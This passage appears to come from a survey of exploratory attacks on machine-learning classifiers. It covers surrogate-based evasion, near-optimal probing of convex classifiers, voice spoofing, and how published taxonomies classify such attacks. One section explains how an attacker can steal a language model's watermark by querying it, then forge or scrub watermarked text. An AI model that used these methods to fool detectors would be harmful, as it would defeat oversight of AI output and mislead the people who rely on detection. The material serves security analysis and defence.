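| Dataset | Exploratory probes accepted | Accuracy of surrogate | Anchor Points attack rate | Reverse Engineering attack rate |
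|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Qsar | 99% | 42% | 99% | 99% |
| CAPTCHA | 92% | 91% | 99% | 97% |
| KDD99 | 91% | 55% | 99% | 93% |
| Credit | 71% | 71% | 98% | 80% |
| Diabetes | 50% | 71% | 98% | 95% |
| Spambase | 50% | 59% | 93% | 71% |

In the Qsar row, a surrogate that was right only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss between two classes, produced attacks that succeeded 99% of the time. Sethi and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs to learn a model only well enough to evade it.

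That conclusion is reasonable, but the Qsar result is weak evidence for it. The researchers measured the surrogate's accuracy by comparing its labels with the true labels in the original dataset. An attacker cares about how closely the surrogate matches the target (its fidelity) on the attack inputs. A surrogate can have low accuracy on the original data and still correctly identify a large region where the target accepts everything.

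Qsar does seem to have such a region. The first column comes from the exploration phase of Anchor Points, and the target accepted 99% of those probes. An attacker who had kept exploring would have done as well as one who trained a surrogate. These probes started from inputs that the target had already accepted, so they aren't a fair sample of the whole feature space. Diabetes and Spambase are better tests, because the target rejected half of the exploratory probes. On Diabetes, both attacks raised the success rate from 50% to at least 95%. On Spambase, Anchor Points reached 93%, but Reverse Engineering reached only 71%.

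### What the effective attack rate leaves out

In these experiments, the attacker's program generated lists of feature values, not actual spam emails, and each list that the target labeled legitimate counted as a success. Nobody checked whether an email with those values could exist or whether it would still work as an advertisement.

Some lists of feature values may be impossible. If the features record each word's share of a message, the shares in a random list can add up to more than the whole message. Even if the values are possible, the attacker has to produce a real object, such as an email, that has them. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) raise this problem about their own work on probing in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, noting that working backward from feature values to an object is generally difficult.

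The classifier may also be right to accept a sample, given its features, if the sample lies in the middle of the region where legitimate inputs occur. Such a sample is a false negative only if a malicious input can have those features and still carry out its attack, as the disguised system calls had to.

How much this matters depends on the application. A bot doesn't need to move the mouse in any particular way, so it can probably match many of the accepted samples, and the 97% and 99% rates on CAPTCHA may be fairly realistic. An intruder has less freedom, because the intrusion determines part of the network traffic. The rates on KDD99 and Spambase are best read as upper limits on how often a real attack built this way would succeed.

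The experiments illustrate that accuracy on held-out data is a poor predictor of how a model handles inputs chosen by an attacker. The defender's model was 99% accurate on KDD99 and 100% accurate on CAPTCHA, yet it accepted more than 90% of the attack samples from each method.

### Targets with more complicated boundaries

Sethi and colleagues kept the linear surrogate and tried four other types of target. One was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input according to the three most similar training examples. Another was a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and the last two were a decision tree and a random forest of 50 trees. Averaging their reported rates over the ten datasets gives these results:

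| Target | Anchor Points | Reverse Engineering | Lowest Reverse Engineering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat support vector machine | 97.7% | 91.2% | 71% (Spambase) |
| Nearest neighbors | 97.0% | 92.9% | 78% (Credit) |
| Curved support vector machine | 93.0% | 85.5% | 50% (Theorem) |
| Random forest | 89.5% | 72.6% | 27% (KDD99) |
| Decision tree | 82.8% | 62.2% | 11% (Spambase) |

The Anchor Points attack lost less effectiveness because it makes no assumption about the shape of the classifier's boundary. The Reverse Engineering attack relies on a linear surrogate, which cannot approximate a decision tree or random forest well because these models divide the feature space into many separate boxes.

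The decision tree trained on Spambase resisted both attacks, accepting only 8% of the Anchor Points samples. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the tree based its decisions on a few key features, while the attacks changed all 57 features at random and so tended to miss the combination that mattered. Sethi and colleagues wondered whether decision trees might be resistant in general. A random forest trained on the same data accepted 99% of the Anchor Points samples and 98% of the Reverse Engineering ones, which is evidence against that. An attacker who noticed which features the tree used could also concentrate on those.

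Sethi and Kantardzic also attacked models that they had trained on the three security datasets with Google's Cloud Prediction service, whose model type Google hadn't disclosed. Both attacks had an effective attack rate of 100% on Spambase and KDD99. On CAPTCHA, the rate was 99% for Anchor Points and 97% for Reverse Engineering. The Spambase surrogate was only 48.1% accurate on the original data. This test shows that the attacks work over an ordinary connection to a remote service whose model is unknown. It doesn't show how much the attacker had to learn, because a model that accepts nearly everything would produce the same figures.

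### Success against variety

Anchor Points had a higher average success rate than the surrogate-based attack against all five types of target. But the surrogate produces more varied attacks, which are harder to block once the defender has seen some of them.

Sethi and Kantardzic measured the variety of successful samples in three ways. One was the average length of a link in the shortest network of straight lines connecting all the samples. On the CAPTCHA dataset, this average was 0.68 for Anchor Points and 1.12 for Reverse Engineering. The gap was similar or larger on most of the other datasets.

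They then simulated a defender who collects all 2,000 attack samples and blacklists them and anything similar enough. The attacker, unaware of this, generates 2,000 more samples from the same anchor points or the same surrogate. The blacklist stopped about 45% of the new Anchor Points samples on average, but on eight of the ten datasets it stopped none of the Reverse Engineering samples. Widening the blacklist to catch them would also have blocked legitimate inputs.

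Part of this difference comes from the settings. In the exploit phase, the random changes had a typical size of 0.1 in the Anchor Points attack and 0.5 in the reverse engineering attack. When Sethi and Kantardzic tried larger changes in the Anchor Points attack on three datasets, the success rate fell quickly. An Anchor Points attacker knows only that the anchor points are safe, and has no way to check a sample far from all of them. A reverse engineering attacker can check such a sample against the surrogate, although the result is unreliable.

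More probes improve the surrogate. On Credit, Theorem and Spambase, the three datasets where Reverse Engineering did worst against the linear target, the success rate rose to about 85% with roughly 1,500 probes. Further probes made little difference.

### Finding the cheapest disguise without mapping the boundary

The attackers described so far would accept any input that got past the classifier. An attacker who starts with a particular malicious input and wants to change it as little as possible has a harder problem. Lowd and Meek solved it for flat boundaries by working out how much weight the classifier gives each feature. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to work out these weights, and that the problem is also manageable for some curved boundaries.

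Their result covers convex-inducing classifiers, where one of the two classes fills a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a ball but not a ring. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of a typical input has a convex accepted region. If the boundary between the classes is flat, both regions are convex.

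Suppose first that the region the classifier labels malicious is convex and that the attacker measures cost by a weighted sum of changes, as Lowd and Meek did. The disguises that cost at most $C$ form a diamond around the original input, and each corner of the diamond changes only one feature. Every point in the diamond is a weighted average of the corners, so if the classifier labels every corner malicious, it must label the whole diamond malicious, and no disguise costing $C$ or less can evade it. If the classifier accepts even one corner, the attacker has a disguise that costs exactly $C$.

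In the toy login system, the script again starts at (0.1, 0.1), with penalties of 3 on click time and 1 on irregularity. At a total penalty of 0.6, the two useful corners are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7). (The other two would push a feature below zero.) Both fail, so no disguise works at that penalty. At 0.9, the corners are (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.0), and the second one passes. The smallest penalty that works is therefore between 0.6 and 0.9, and the attacker can keep narrowing that range toward the true answer, 0.8. The attacker never learns how much weight click time carries, and only needs to know that changing it doesn't help at this penalty.

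The number of rounds depends on how much the attacker knows at the start and how close to the minimum they want to get:

$$L_\varepsilon=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)}\right\rceil$$

Here $C^-$ is the cost of a disguise known to work, $C^+$ is a cost known to be too low, and the attacker accepts a disguise that costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum. If $C^-$ is 16 times $C^+$ and the attacker wants to get within 10% of the minimum, five rounds are enough. With $D$ features, each round has $2D$ corners to test, so the search takes at most $2DL_\varepsilon$ probes.

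The other cases are harder. The table compares them for a classifier with 57 features, the number in Spambase, and the same starting range and precision.

| Convex region | How the attacker measures cost | Probes needed | With 57 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Weighted sum of changes | At most $2DL_\varepsilon$ | At most 570 |
| Accepted | Weighted sum of changes | On the order of $D^5$ | Around 600 million, before constant and logarithmic factors |
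| Malicious | Straight-line distance | At least $\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$ | More than $10^{20}$ |

For the first case, Nelson and colleagues also give a refined search that takes on the order of $L_\varepsilon+\sqrt{L_\varepsilon}\,D$ probes. They prove that any method needs at least the larger of $D$ and $L_\varepsilon$ probes in the worst case, so there isn't much room for improvement.

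When the accepted region is the convex one, testing the diamond's corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch that region in the middle of a side. The attacker instead repeatedly takes a random walk through the accepted region, estimates its center, and cuts away a part that can't contain a disguise that changes the message less. This finds a near-optimal disguise with high probability. Computer scientists call the method efficient because the number of probes grows as a power of the number of features rather than exponentially. It is still impractical against a mail service, which would not answer 600 million probes from a spammer.

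The last row shows how much the number of probes depends on the way the attacker measures changes. With straight-line distance, the acceptable disguises form a ball, which has no corners, so the attacker has to probe in every direction. In 57 dimensions there are far too many directions for that. This lower bound on the number of probes holds for any method the attacker uses.

Nelson and colleagues assume an unusually well-placed attacker, who knows the features, can send any combination of values, and always gets a correct answer from a classifier that never changes. A classifier that varies its answers at random, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed, breaks the last assumption. The attacker must also know that one of the regions is convex, but does not need to know which, because they can run both searches. The probes all lie on lines leading out from the input the attacker wants to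 send, which could reveal the attack. Nelson and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how exposed a classifier is in the worst case.

Whether near-optimal evasion counts as reverse engineering depends partly on how the term is defined. The abstract says that near-optimal evasion doesn't require reverse engineering the decision boundary, and learning a convex boundary in full can take exponentially many probes. But Nelson's doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), classifies near-optimal evasion as partial reverse engineering. That seems the better description, because the attacker learns something about the decision rule from the classifier's answers, but only near the disguise that changes the attack least.

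### Transfer from surrogate to target

An attack transfers if the attacker builds it against one model and it also works against another. Every attack that relies on a surrogate must transfer to succeed, because the attacker tests the samples on the surrogate, but the target's output determines whether the attack works.

Suppose an attacker's surrogate for stage one of the toy login system accepts visitors when $1.1x_1+0.9x_2\ge 1$, while the true rule is $x_1+x_2\ge 1$. An input of (0.8, 0.14) scores 1.006 on the surrogate and passes, but its true total is 0.94, so the real system rejects it. The attacker can guard against such errors by going further past the surrogate's boundary. An input of (0.9, 0.2) scores 1.17 on the surrogate, and its true total of 1.1 is enough to pass. This safety margin makes transfer more likely but requires larger changes to the input.

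The surrogate and the target don't have to be the same type of model. Sethi and Kantardzic cite 2016 work by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showing that adversarial samples can transfer between different families of classifier. The experiments with a linear surrogate also support this, although its samples transferred much less well to decision trees than to nearest-neighbor targets. Keeping the model type secret therefore gives a defender only a little protection.

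Attackers who can get a similar model can also use transfer without probing the target. The contributors to the fifth ASVspoof challenge did this by testing their fake speech on surrogate detectors.

### Stealing a watermark

A language model's owner may want to be able to recognize text that the model wrote. One way is to add a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens each time the model is about to choose the next one. The model favors green tokens slightly. The detector, which has the key, counts the green tokens in a text and calculates

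$$z=\frac{n-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the length of the text, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. In an ordinary text of 400 tokens with $\gamma=0.25$, about 100 tokens would be green by chance. If 160 are green, $z$ is about 6.9, which is far too high to be a coincidence.

The design's security depends on the key, but *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker can attack it without recovering the key. The attacker sends ordinary prompts to the watermarked model and looks for tokens that appear in its answers more often in a given context than they would in unwatermarked text. Those tokens are probably green in that context. This gives the attacker only an approximation of the rule, but that is enough for two different attacks.

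In the spoofing attack, the attacker writes text with another model and steers it toward tokens that are probably green. The detector then attributes the text to a model that never produced it. Someone could use this to make a company's model appear to have written something offensive. In the opposite attack, called scrubbing, the attacker rewrites watermarked text and steers away from green tokens, so the detector no longer recognizes it. Scrubbing is a form of evasion, so an attacker can use the same stolen rule for both spoofing and evasion.

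Jovanović and colleagues sent 30,000 queries to learn the watermarking rules, which would have cost $42 at OpenAI's January 2024 prices for ChatGPT. About 10,000 queries would have worked nearly as well. They focused on a watermark that earlier researchers had thought safe from spoofing. On average, more than 80% of the forged texts passed as watermarked when the detector was set to wrongly flag at most one ordinary text in a thousand. For another scheme that was harder to learn, between 54% and 77% passed. In the scrubbing tests, an existing paraphrasing program removed the main watermark from at most 3% of long texts by itself, and from 76% to 90% when it used the stolen rule.

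These success rates are more meaningful than the effective attack rate, because Jovanović and colleagues also checked whether the text was usable. A forged text counted only if GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for accuracy, consistency and style, and a rewritten text had to keep the meaning of the original. An automated judge can be wrong, but the check excludes the gibberish an attacker could easily produce by stringing green tokens together.

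The attacker had some advantages. Jovanović and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the watermarking scheme except the key, which is the usual assumption in cryptography. They also worked with fairly small open models, and at the time they knew of no company that had deployed a watermark for language models. In a further experiment, the spoofing still succeeded when the model's owner used several keys, an obvious countermeasure.

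Later researchers have mostly extended the attack. *DITTO* (2025) describes 2024 work by Zhang and colleagues, who claimed that they could recover green lists through mathematical optimization and remove the watermark without access to the detector. It also cites a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that trains a surrogate for the model's output and uses it to remove the watermark, another case of an attack on a surrogate carrying over to the target. According to *DITTO*, most of this research has focused on stealing and removing watermarks and has treated spoofing as a by-product. Its own attack is designed for spoofing and is based on distillation, so an attacker can forge a model's watermark with the same technique used to copy its skills.

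## How taxonomies group the three attacks

An attacker who steals a watermark first queries a model to learn its watermarking rule, then uses the rule to forge watermarked text. Researchers have counted this both as one exploratory attack, because neither step affects the model's training, and as two, because learning a rule and forging text are different aims. Part of the disagreement arose because the definition of "exploratory" changed twice in the term's first five years, in papers that share several authors.

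### Three definitions of "exploratory"

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, described exploratory attacks as ways of finding things out. The attacker leaves the training alone and gathers information by other means, for example by sending the classifier probes or by studying it offline.

The same paper's distinction between attacks and intrusions helps explain its emphasis on discovery. Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for actions against the learning system, and call an action against the computer it protects an "intrusion". Their exploratory integrity attack means finding an intrusion that the detector would permit, and breaking into the machine comes afterward. On this reading, Wagner and Soto's attack was the automated search for a disguised sequence of system calls, a good example of offline analysis, and the sequence itself was an intrusion.

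In their 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues shifted the emphasis to exploiting the classifier's mistakes. They wrote that the attacker only "possibly" observes the classifier's decisions, so discovering information became optional.

The game they use to define these attacks shows what the change leaves out. Once the classifier is in use, the outcome for both sides depends on a total cost:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x,f(x),y)$$

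Here $E$ is the set of inputs the classifier receives, $f(x)$ is the label it gives to input $x$, $y$ is the true label, and $C$ is the cost of that combination. An attacker can copy a logistic regression model with 41 random probes, as Tramèr and colleagues did. If the service labels all 41 correctly, the total cost is the same as for an honest customer who sent the same inputs, even though the attacker now has a copy of the model.

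Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (a different work from the NIST taxonomy of the same name), again described exploratory attacks as discovering information, now about the detector "or its training data". They also kept the 2010 description of an attacker who sends inputs and possibly observes the results. To the kinds of security violation they added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to infer confidential information used in training.

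Huang and colleagues define a privacy violation as compromising the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. This definition covers membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. It's less clear that it covers copying the decision rule, since a copied rule may reveal nothing about the users.

The definitions give different answers about cases that have already come up:

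| Case | Discovers information about the model? | Exploits a misclassification? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder works out a disguise offline and uses it | Yes | Yes |
| A spammer probes a filter for the cheapest message that passes | Yes | Yes |
| A customer copies a paid model to avoid its fees | Yes | No |
| An impostor plays a recording without testing it first | No | Yes |
| A spammer forges a victim's address to flood their inbox | No | No |

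All five leave the model's training unchanged, so a definition that requires only this covers every row. It is the easiest definition to apply consistently, but it doesn't specify what the attacker is trying to do. Even Barreno and colleagues needed this broader sense in 2010, because they counted the flooded inbox as exploratory although the filter makes no mistake.

### Where the 2010 survey put published attacks

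In their survey, Barreno and colleagues say that some exploratory integrity attacks use mimicry, imitating the statistical properties of normal traffic. Under this heading they list Tan and colleagues' altered system calls, Fogla and Lee's blending attacks and the good-word attacks on spam filters, and they also discuss Wagner and Soto. They distinguish the attacks only by specificity. Tan and colleagues' attack is targeted, the blending attacks are indiscriminate, and good-word attacks can be either.

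The survey puts Lowd and Meek's search for the smallest change in the same category, although it discusses the work under the heading of reverse engineering. The category is reasonable for this work because the attacker learns about the filter only to get a message through. It would be an odd category for Tramèr and colleagues' attacks on paid prediction services, which came six years after the survey and may yield only a copy of the model.

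The survey by Barreno and colleagues does not cover biometric spoofing. They use the verb "spoof" to describe mimicry, writing that some attackers have to spoof normal behavior and citing Chung and Mok, who showed that parts of a web request are easy to fake. The survey's closest match to spoofing in the narrower sense is the forged sender or source address, which they treat as a way to deny service.

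The survey also includes a mimicry attack outside the exploratory category, Chung and Mok's "allergy attack" on Autograph, a system that writes rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph identifies infected machines by their behavior, such as scanning the network, and then derives blocking rules from the traffic those machines send. The attacker scans the network so that Autograph classifies the attacking machine as infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for some resource. Autograph learns to block those requests.

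As in a blending attack, the packets look like normal traffic. But this attacker wants the system to learn from them, so Barreno and colleagues classify the attack as causative. Attackers can therefore imitate normal inputs in both causative and exploratory attacks, and mimicry belongs under exploratory attacks in a taxonomy only when the target classifier isn't learning from the imitation.

### Two groupings from the same researchers

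Sethi and colleagues list mimicry, spoofing and reverse engineering side by side in one sentence, calling them "all forms of exploratory attacks". Sethi and Kantardzic arrange them on two levels. They adopt Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' division of exploratory attacks into evasion and reverse engineering, and treat mimicry and spoofing as two techniques for evasion.

The flat list came before the nested version, although the first is dated 2018 and the second 2017, so the dates don't show that the researchers abandoned the finer distinction. Sethi and Kantardzic describe the paper with the flat list as an earlier version of their own, then under consideration at a workshop. The two groupings don't really conflict, since Sethi and colleagues also give the division into evasion and reverse engineering in their review of related work. The sentence with all three attacks comes from their introduction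 and reads more like a quick list of examples than a considered classification.

Both papers cite the same work for each label. For spoofing, they cite Akhtar and colleagues' tests with fake faces and fingerprints, a natural choice. The works cited for mimicry and reverse engineering are mainly about defenses. For reverse engineering, they cite Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who proposed randomly varying a classifier's answers and tested how well classifiers resist three ways of choosing probes: at random, by the attacker's uncertainty, and by a selective method.

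For mimicry, Sethi and Kantardzic cite Smutz and Stavrou, who added the "uncertain" verdict to a malware detector. They also credit Smutz and Stavrou with the Mimicus tool, but their footnote points to a code repository under Šrndić's name, and Šrndić and Laskov had used the tool two years before Smutz and Stavrou. The idea of a mimicry attack goes back at least to Wagner and Soto's 2002 paper, which Sethi and Kantardzic cite for a different point.

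These citations supply an example of each attack, but the reason for grouping them has to come from the two papers' general description of exploratory attacks, which gather information about a system and then exploit it to create inputs that avoid detection. That description fits a spammer who reverse engineers a filter and then disguises the spam to get past it, but not an impostor who plays a recording found online, because the impostor gathers no information about the system.

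The division into evasion and reverse engineering has a problem of its own. One would expect it to separate attackers who want to get something past the classifier from attackers who want knowledge. As Sethi and Kantardzic explain it, though, the difference is mostly how much the attacker knows. Evasion is for attackers with limited information, such as a few legitimate samples, while reverse engineering exposes the important features and so permits more sophisticated attacks. Either way, the attacker usually ends up evading the classifier. (Sethi and colleagues do add that reverse engineering can be a goal in itself, or the first step toward an availability attack.)

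Their own example shows how hard this line is to hold. Sethi and colleagues illustrate evasion with a spammer who writes "SALE" as "SA1E". Sethi and Kantardzic explain how the spammer might know to change that word: send two messages that differ only in "Sale" and see whether the filter blocks the one that contains it. Such a pair is one of Lowd and Meek's sign witnesses, so the evasion begins with a small amount of reverse engineering. (Both papers call this a good-word attack, but a good-word attack adds innocent words, and Huang and colleagues treat misspelling as a separate technique.)

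Other examples raise the same problem. Both papers cite the same 2016 work by Xu, Qi and Evans on both sides of the division, once as a general method of evasion and once as a tool for reverse engineering. This may be a slip in the references. But the method, as the two papers describe it, breeds variants of a malicious sample and keeps those that score better, so it could hardly work without learning something from the scores. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that also mixes the categories, which John Graham-Cumming presented at a conference in 2004. It trains a second spam filter on the target's feedback and uses this surrogate to find good words for mimicry.

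### Schemes that separate learning from evading

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, begins by sharply distinguishing two kinds of attack on a model in use. Exploratory attacks make the model produce particular outputs, and oracle attacks extract the model itself. *SoK* thus uses "exploratory" for attacks that don't discover information, although Barreno and colleagues introduced the term ten years earlier for attacks that do.

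They drop the distinction in their section on threats, where they call all attacks at this stage exploratory, whether the attacker wants a wrong output or evidence about the model. An oracle attack is then one kind of exploratory attack. Quoting only one of these passages will misstate their position, so their table classifying published attacks is a safer guide.

That table separates attacks on integrity, which cause wrong predictions, from attacks on privacy. The privacy attacks are membership inference, extraction of training data, and extraction of the model. Papernot and colleagues state that a model's structure and parameters can be valuable property that needs to stay confidential. Copying a paid model as a customer therefore clearly counts as a privacy attack, whereas the 2011 definition of privacy left this case unclear.

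The table also records whether the attacker can choose the model's input directly or can reach the model only through the rest of the system, for instance by putting something in front of a camera. This distinction can separate two kinds of spoofing, presentation attacks and injection attacks, which would look the same on the axes of Barreno and colleagues.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) fully separates reverse engineering from evasion. It recognizes three fundamental types of attack: data poisoning, reverse engineering and test-time evasion. It defines exploratory attacks as those that seek information about the decision rule or the training data, and applies the term only to reverse engineering. Evasion is therefore neither causative nor exploratory. This is strange for a scheme that borrows both terms from Barreno and colleagues,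 but it gives "exploratory" a single meaning.

Miller and colleagues treat the attack types as related, and worry about reverse engineering more as a step toward evasion than as a way to avoid fees. They still compare defenses against reverse engineering and evasion separately, because a method that detects suspicious querying won't necessarily detect a single altered image.

Mimicry fits their definition of test-time evasion well. In such an attack, somebody alters an input so that the classifier's decision changes and no longer matches what people would decide. An analyst who understood Wagner and Soto's disguised system calls would still call them an intrusion, even if the detector did not flag them.

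Spoofing is harder to classify. Suppose an impostor plays a good recording of the account holder to the voice check in the toy login system. A panel of listeners would identify the voice as the account holder's, and the matcher does too, so by this test no evasion has taken place. The listeners would change their minds if they could see the loudspeaker, so the answer depends on what they are allowed to observe. The impostor also hasn't altered an existing input to move it across a boundary, and may only have recorded a phone call.

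Miller and colleagues include altered images and audio that let someone into a building. They mention voice cloning only as a way an attacker could defeat one of the defenses, the speaker recognition protecting a voice assistant. None of their three types is designed for an attacker who presents a faithful copy of the real thing.

### The current NIST and MITRE schemes

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and also by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which seems a fair way to handle attacks that are alike in some respects and different in others. They place evasion, which includes mimicry, and model extraction together in the deployment stage but separate them by goal, treating evasion as a violation of integrity and model extraction as an attack on privacy.

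NIST published this edition in March 2025 and lists it as final. Vassilev's slides describe the taxonomy as maintained annually and mention a later edition without giving its year, so the details may change.

*ATLAS* (2020) is a growing catalog of attacks on AI systems, maintained by the American research organization MITRE. It groups its entries by "tactic", which is what the adversary is trying to achieve at one point in an operation. None of the 16 tactics in version 2026.07 corresponds to exploratory attacks as a group.

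ATLAS divides these attacks among several tactics. Defense Evasion covers getting past security software such as malware detectors, so it is the obvious place for mimicry. Exfiltration covers stealing information about an AI system. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, which includes training a proxy model (ATLAS's term for a surrogate), crafting inputs to fool the target, and poisoning the target. AI Attack Staging therefore includes both causative and exploratory attacks.

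Reverse engineering can come under more than one tactic, depending on its purpose. MITRE notes in its description of Exfiltration that an adversary may steal information for its commercial value or for use in later operations. An older ATLAS entry, preserved by the threat-sharing project MISP, describes the second purpose, in which the adversary builds a surrogate model to prepare an evasion. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) puts membership inference, a privacy attack that uses the same kind of access, under Exfiltration.

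Mimicry and spoofing are also spread across several tactics. Under Command and Control, MITRE observes that adversaries often imitate normal traffic to hide their communication with machines they have taken over, which is mimicry for a purpose other than fooling a classifier about one input. Someone who holds a mask up to a camera would need AI Model Access, an ATLAS tactic that includes access to the physical environment where a model's data originates. Initial Access would also be relevant because its listed targets include sensors.

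ATLAS is therefore better for describing a whole campaign than for classifying an attack. If a spammer copies a filter and then evades it, the investigator can record the access, the training of the surrogate and the evasion separately instead of choosing a single label. But 16 tactics are much less convenient than two or three types for a designer who wants to know which attacks a new filter might face.

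### The case for grouping by stage

A defender can usually tell at what stage an attack occurs before learning its purpose. If a mail service receives 10,000 nearly identical messages from one account, the sender is probably testing the filter, but the service can't tell from them whether the sender wants to copy the filter, get spam past it or study it for a paper. The service does know that the messages arrive through the same channel as ordinary mail, and that inspecting last year's training data won't stop them.

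The available defenses also depend partly on the stage. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed hiding information from the attacker as a defense against every kind of exploratory attack they considered. Against causative attacks, they proposed regularization, which penalizes complicated decision rules during training so that a few bad examples have less influence. They called these proposals speculative, but it is sound to distinguish measures that protect the learning process from those that limit what outsiders can do with the finished model.

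Grouping by stage puts together some attacks that have little in common. Keeping the model secret hinders an attacker who depends on its answers, but it does not stop one whose recording would match anyway. The grouping can also separate attackers who are doing almost the same thing. Papernot and colleagues count reading the training data as an attack on the training phase, even if the attacker changes nothing and only wants to build a surrogate. An attacker who builds the same surrogate from queries belongs to the later phase, although both may go on to send identical disguised files.

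The stages are also less distinct if the classifier keeps learning. A filter that retrains on incoming mail may train on the 10,000 probes. If the probes shift its decision boundary, the sender has carried out a causative attack, perhaps unintentionally.

### The case for grouping by objective

An attacker's objective determines what counts as success, and so what a defender should measure. A bank worried about fake voices needs to know how many fakes its system accepts, while a company that sells predictions needs to know how closely someone could copy its model. The company's error rate doesn't measure this, because someone could copy the model without causing a single false negative. This is the strongest reason for separating reverse engineering from mimicry and spoofing, and the privacy category exists largely because reverse engineering fit neither of the original two kinds of violation.

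But attackers pursue objectives in sequence, and a label usually records only one of them. A spammer who copies a filter, for example, wants the copy first and delivered spam later. If a company's lawyers handle extraction and its security team handles evasion, the lawyers may see some accounts that broke the terms of service while the security team sees a sudden run of successful spam, and neither group has a reason to connect the two.

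Grouping by objective also brings together attacks that need different defenses. The 2010 survey's integrity category includes the "red herring" attack on Polygraph, a program that learns to recognize computer worms. The attacker puts an irrelevant feature into every malicious sample that Polygraph will learn from, so Polygraph learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the worm. The attacker then releases worms without it. This produces a false negative, as does padding an attack with harmless system calls. But the defender has to check the training samples to stop the red herring, and those samples may be sound in the padded attack.

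## The three attacks compared on one system

The effort each of the three attacks takes is easier to compare on the toy login system than across papers about spam, network traffic and fingerprints. Stage one accepts a visitor as human if click time and mouse irregularity add up to at least 1. Stage two accepts a claimed identity if the voice score is at least 0.8. The attacker's bot has a click time of 0.2 and an irregularity of 0.3, which total 0.5, so stage one rejects it.

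### Copying a typical person

The attacker records a few people using a mouse and finds that a typical person scores 0.6 on both features. To match, the bot has to change by 0.4 on click time and 0.3 on irregularity, a straight-line distance of

$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$$

The bot's total is now 1.2, and it passes on its first visit. The attacker has sent no probes and doesn't know where the threshold is or that stage one adds the two features together.

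The attacker needs a rough idea of what stage one measures, since a bot that copied people's typing speed would still fail. In the example that inspired the toy system, Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker guesses that click time matters, then tries values from a public chart of human reaction times to see which pass. That attack combines mimicry with a little reverse engineering. The attacker could instead play back a complete recording of one person's mouse movements and clicks, which would reproduce even features the attacker doesn't know about.

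### Finding the boundary

Clicking more slowly takes the bot more time, so the attacker may want a smaller change. The line segment from the bot at (0.2, 0.3) to the typical person at (0.6, 0.6) must cross the decision boundary. A line search of ten probes locates the crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's length, at about (0.486, 0.514).

For a second segment, the attacker leaves click time at 0.2 and raises irregularity to 1. The attacker uses one probe to confirm that this end passes and ten more to find the crossing at about (0.2, 0.8). The attacker assumes the boundary is straight, so two crossings are enough to locate it approximately, but checking that assumption would require a third. The nearest accepted point to the original bot is about (0.45, 0.55), a change of 0.354. This is 29% smaller than the change needed to copy the typical person, and finding it takes 21 probes.

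Nearly all of this reduction came from the first ten probes, because the first crossing is only 0.357 from the bot. The other 11 probes reduced the change by just 0.003. The attacker mainly learned the slope of the boundary from them, which also gives the best disguise for any other bot or any other way of measuring the change.

The first crossing was so good partly by luck, because the typical person lay almost straight across the boundary from the bot. If the attacker had recorded someone at (0.3, 0.9) instead, the first crossing would have been 0.434 away, and knowing the slope would have helped more.

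The smaller disguise is also more fragile. If the defender raises the threshold to 1.1, the bot at (0.45, 0.55) fails, but the bot that copied a typical person still passes.

### Playing a recording

The attacker now wants to get into a particular account, but stage two scores the attacker's own voice at 0.3. When the attacker plays a recording of the account holder saying the phrase, the score rises to 0.93 and the system accepts the claim.

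This attack requires a recording of the right person saying the right words, but no probes and no knowledge of the matcher's features, its threshold or the stored template. A public sample of typical speech would not work, whereas almost anyone's mouse movements would have worked in stage one.

An attacker who has no recording may be able to use probes if the system reveals its scores. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, attacked five speaker recognition models without any sample of the victim's voice. In these models, the template of a voice is a list of numbers. The researchers trained their own model to turn such a list back into speech, then adjusted the list according to the scores the attacked models returned.

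The attack succeeded every time, after about 300 attempts on average, when the threshold was set so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common. Adjusting the sound directly, as earlier attackers had done, took about 6,300 attempts on average. At a stricter threshold, the attack averaged about 800 attempts and direct adjustment about 13,600.

A second version of the attack made 50 attempts to estimate the victim's list and then generated one piece of speech. Depending on the model, the speech passed between 62% and 92% of the time at the looser threshold and between 17% and 60% at the stricter one. The researchers did not try to get past liveness detection and did not get permission from commercial providers to test their services, so the success rate against a bank is unknown.

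### The comparison

The table uses the figures from the toy system.

| | Mimicry | Reverse engineering | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate goal | Pass as an ordinary human visitor | Learn where the boundary lies | Pass as the account holder |
| What the attacker imitates or learns | Imitates the click time and irregularity of a typical person | Learns two crossings, and from them the line | Imitates one person's voice |
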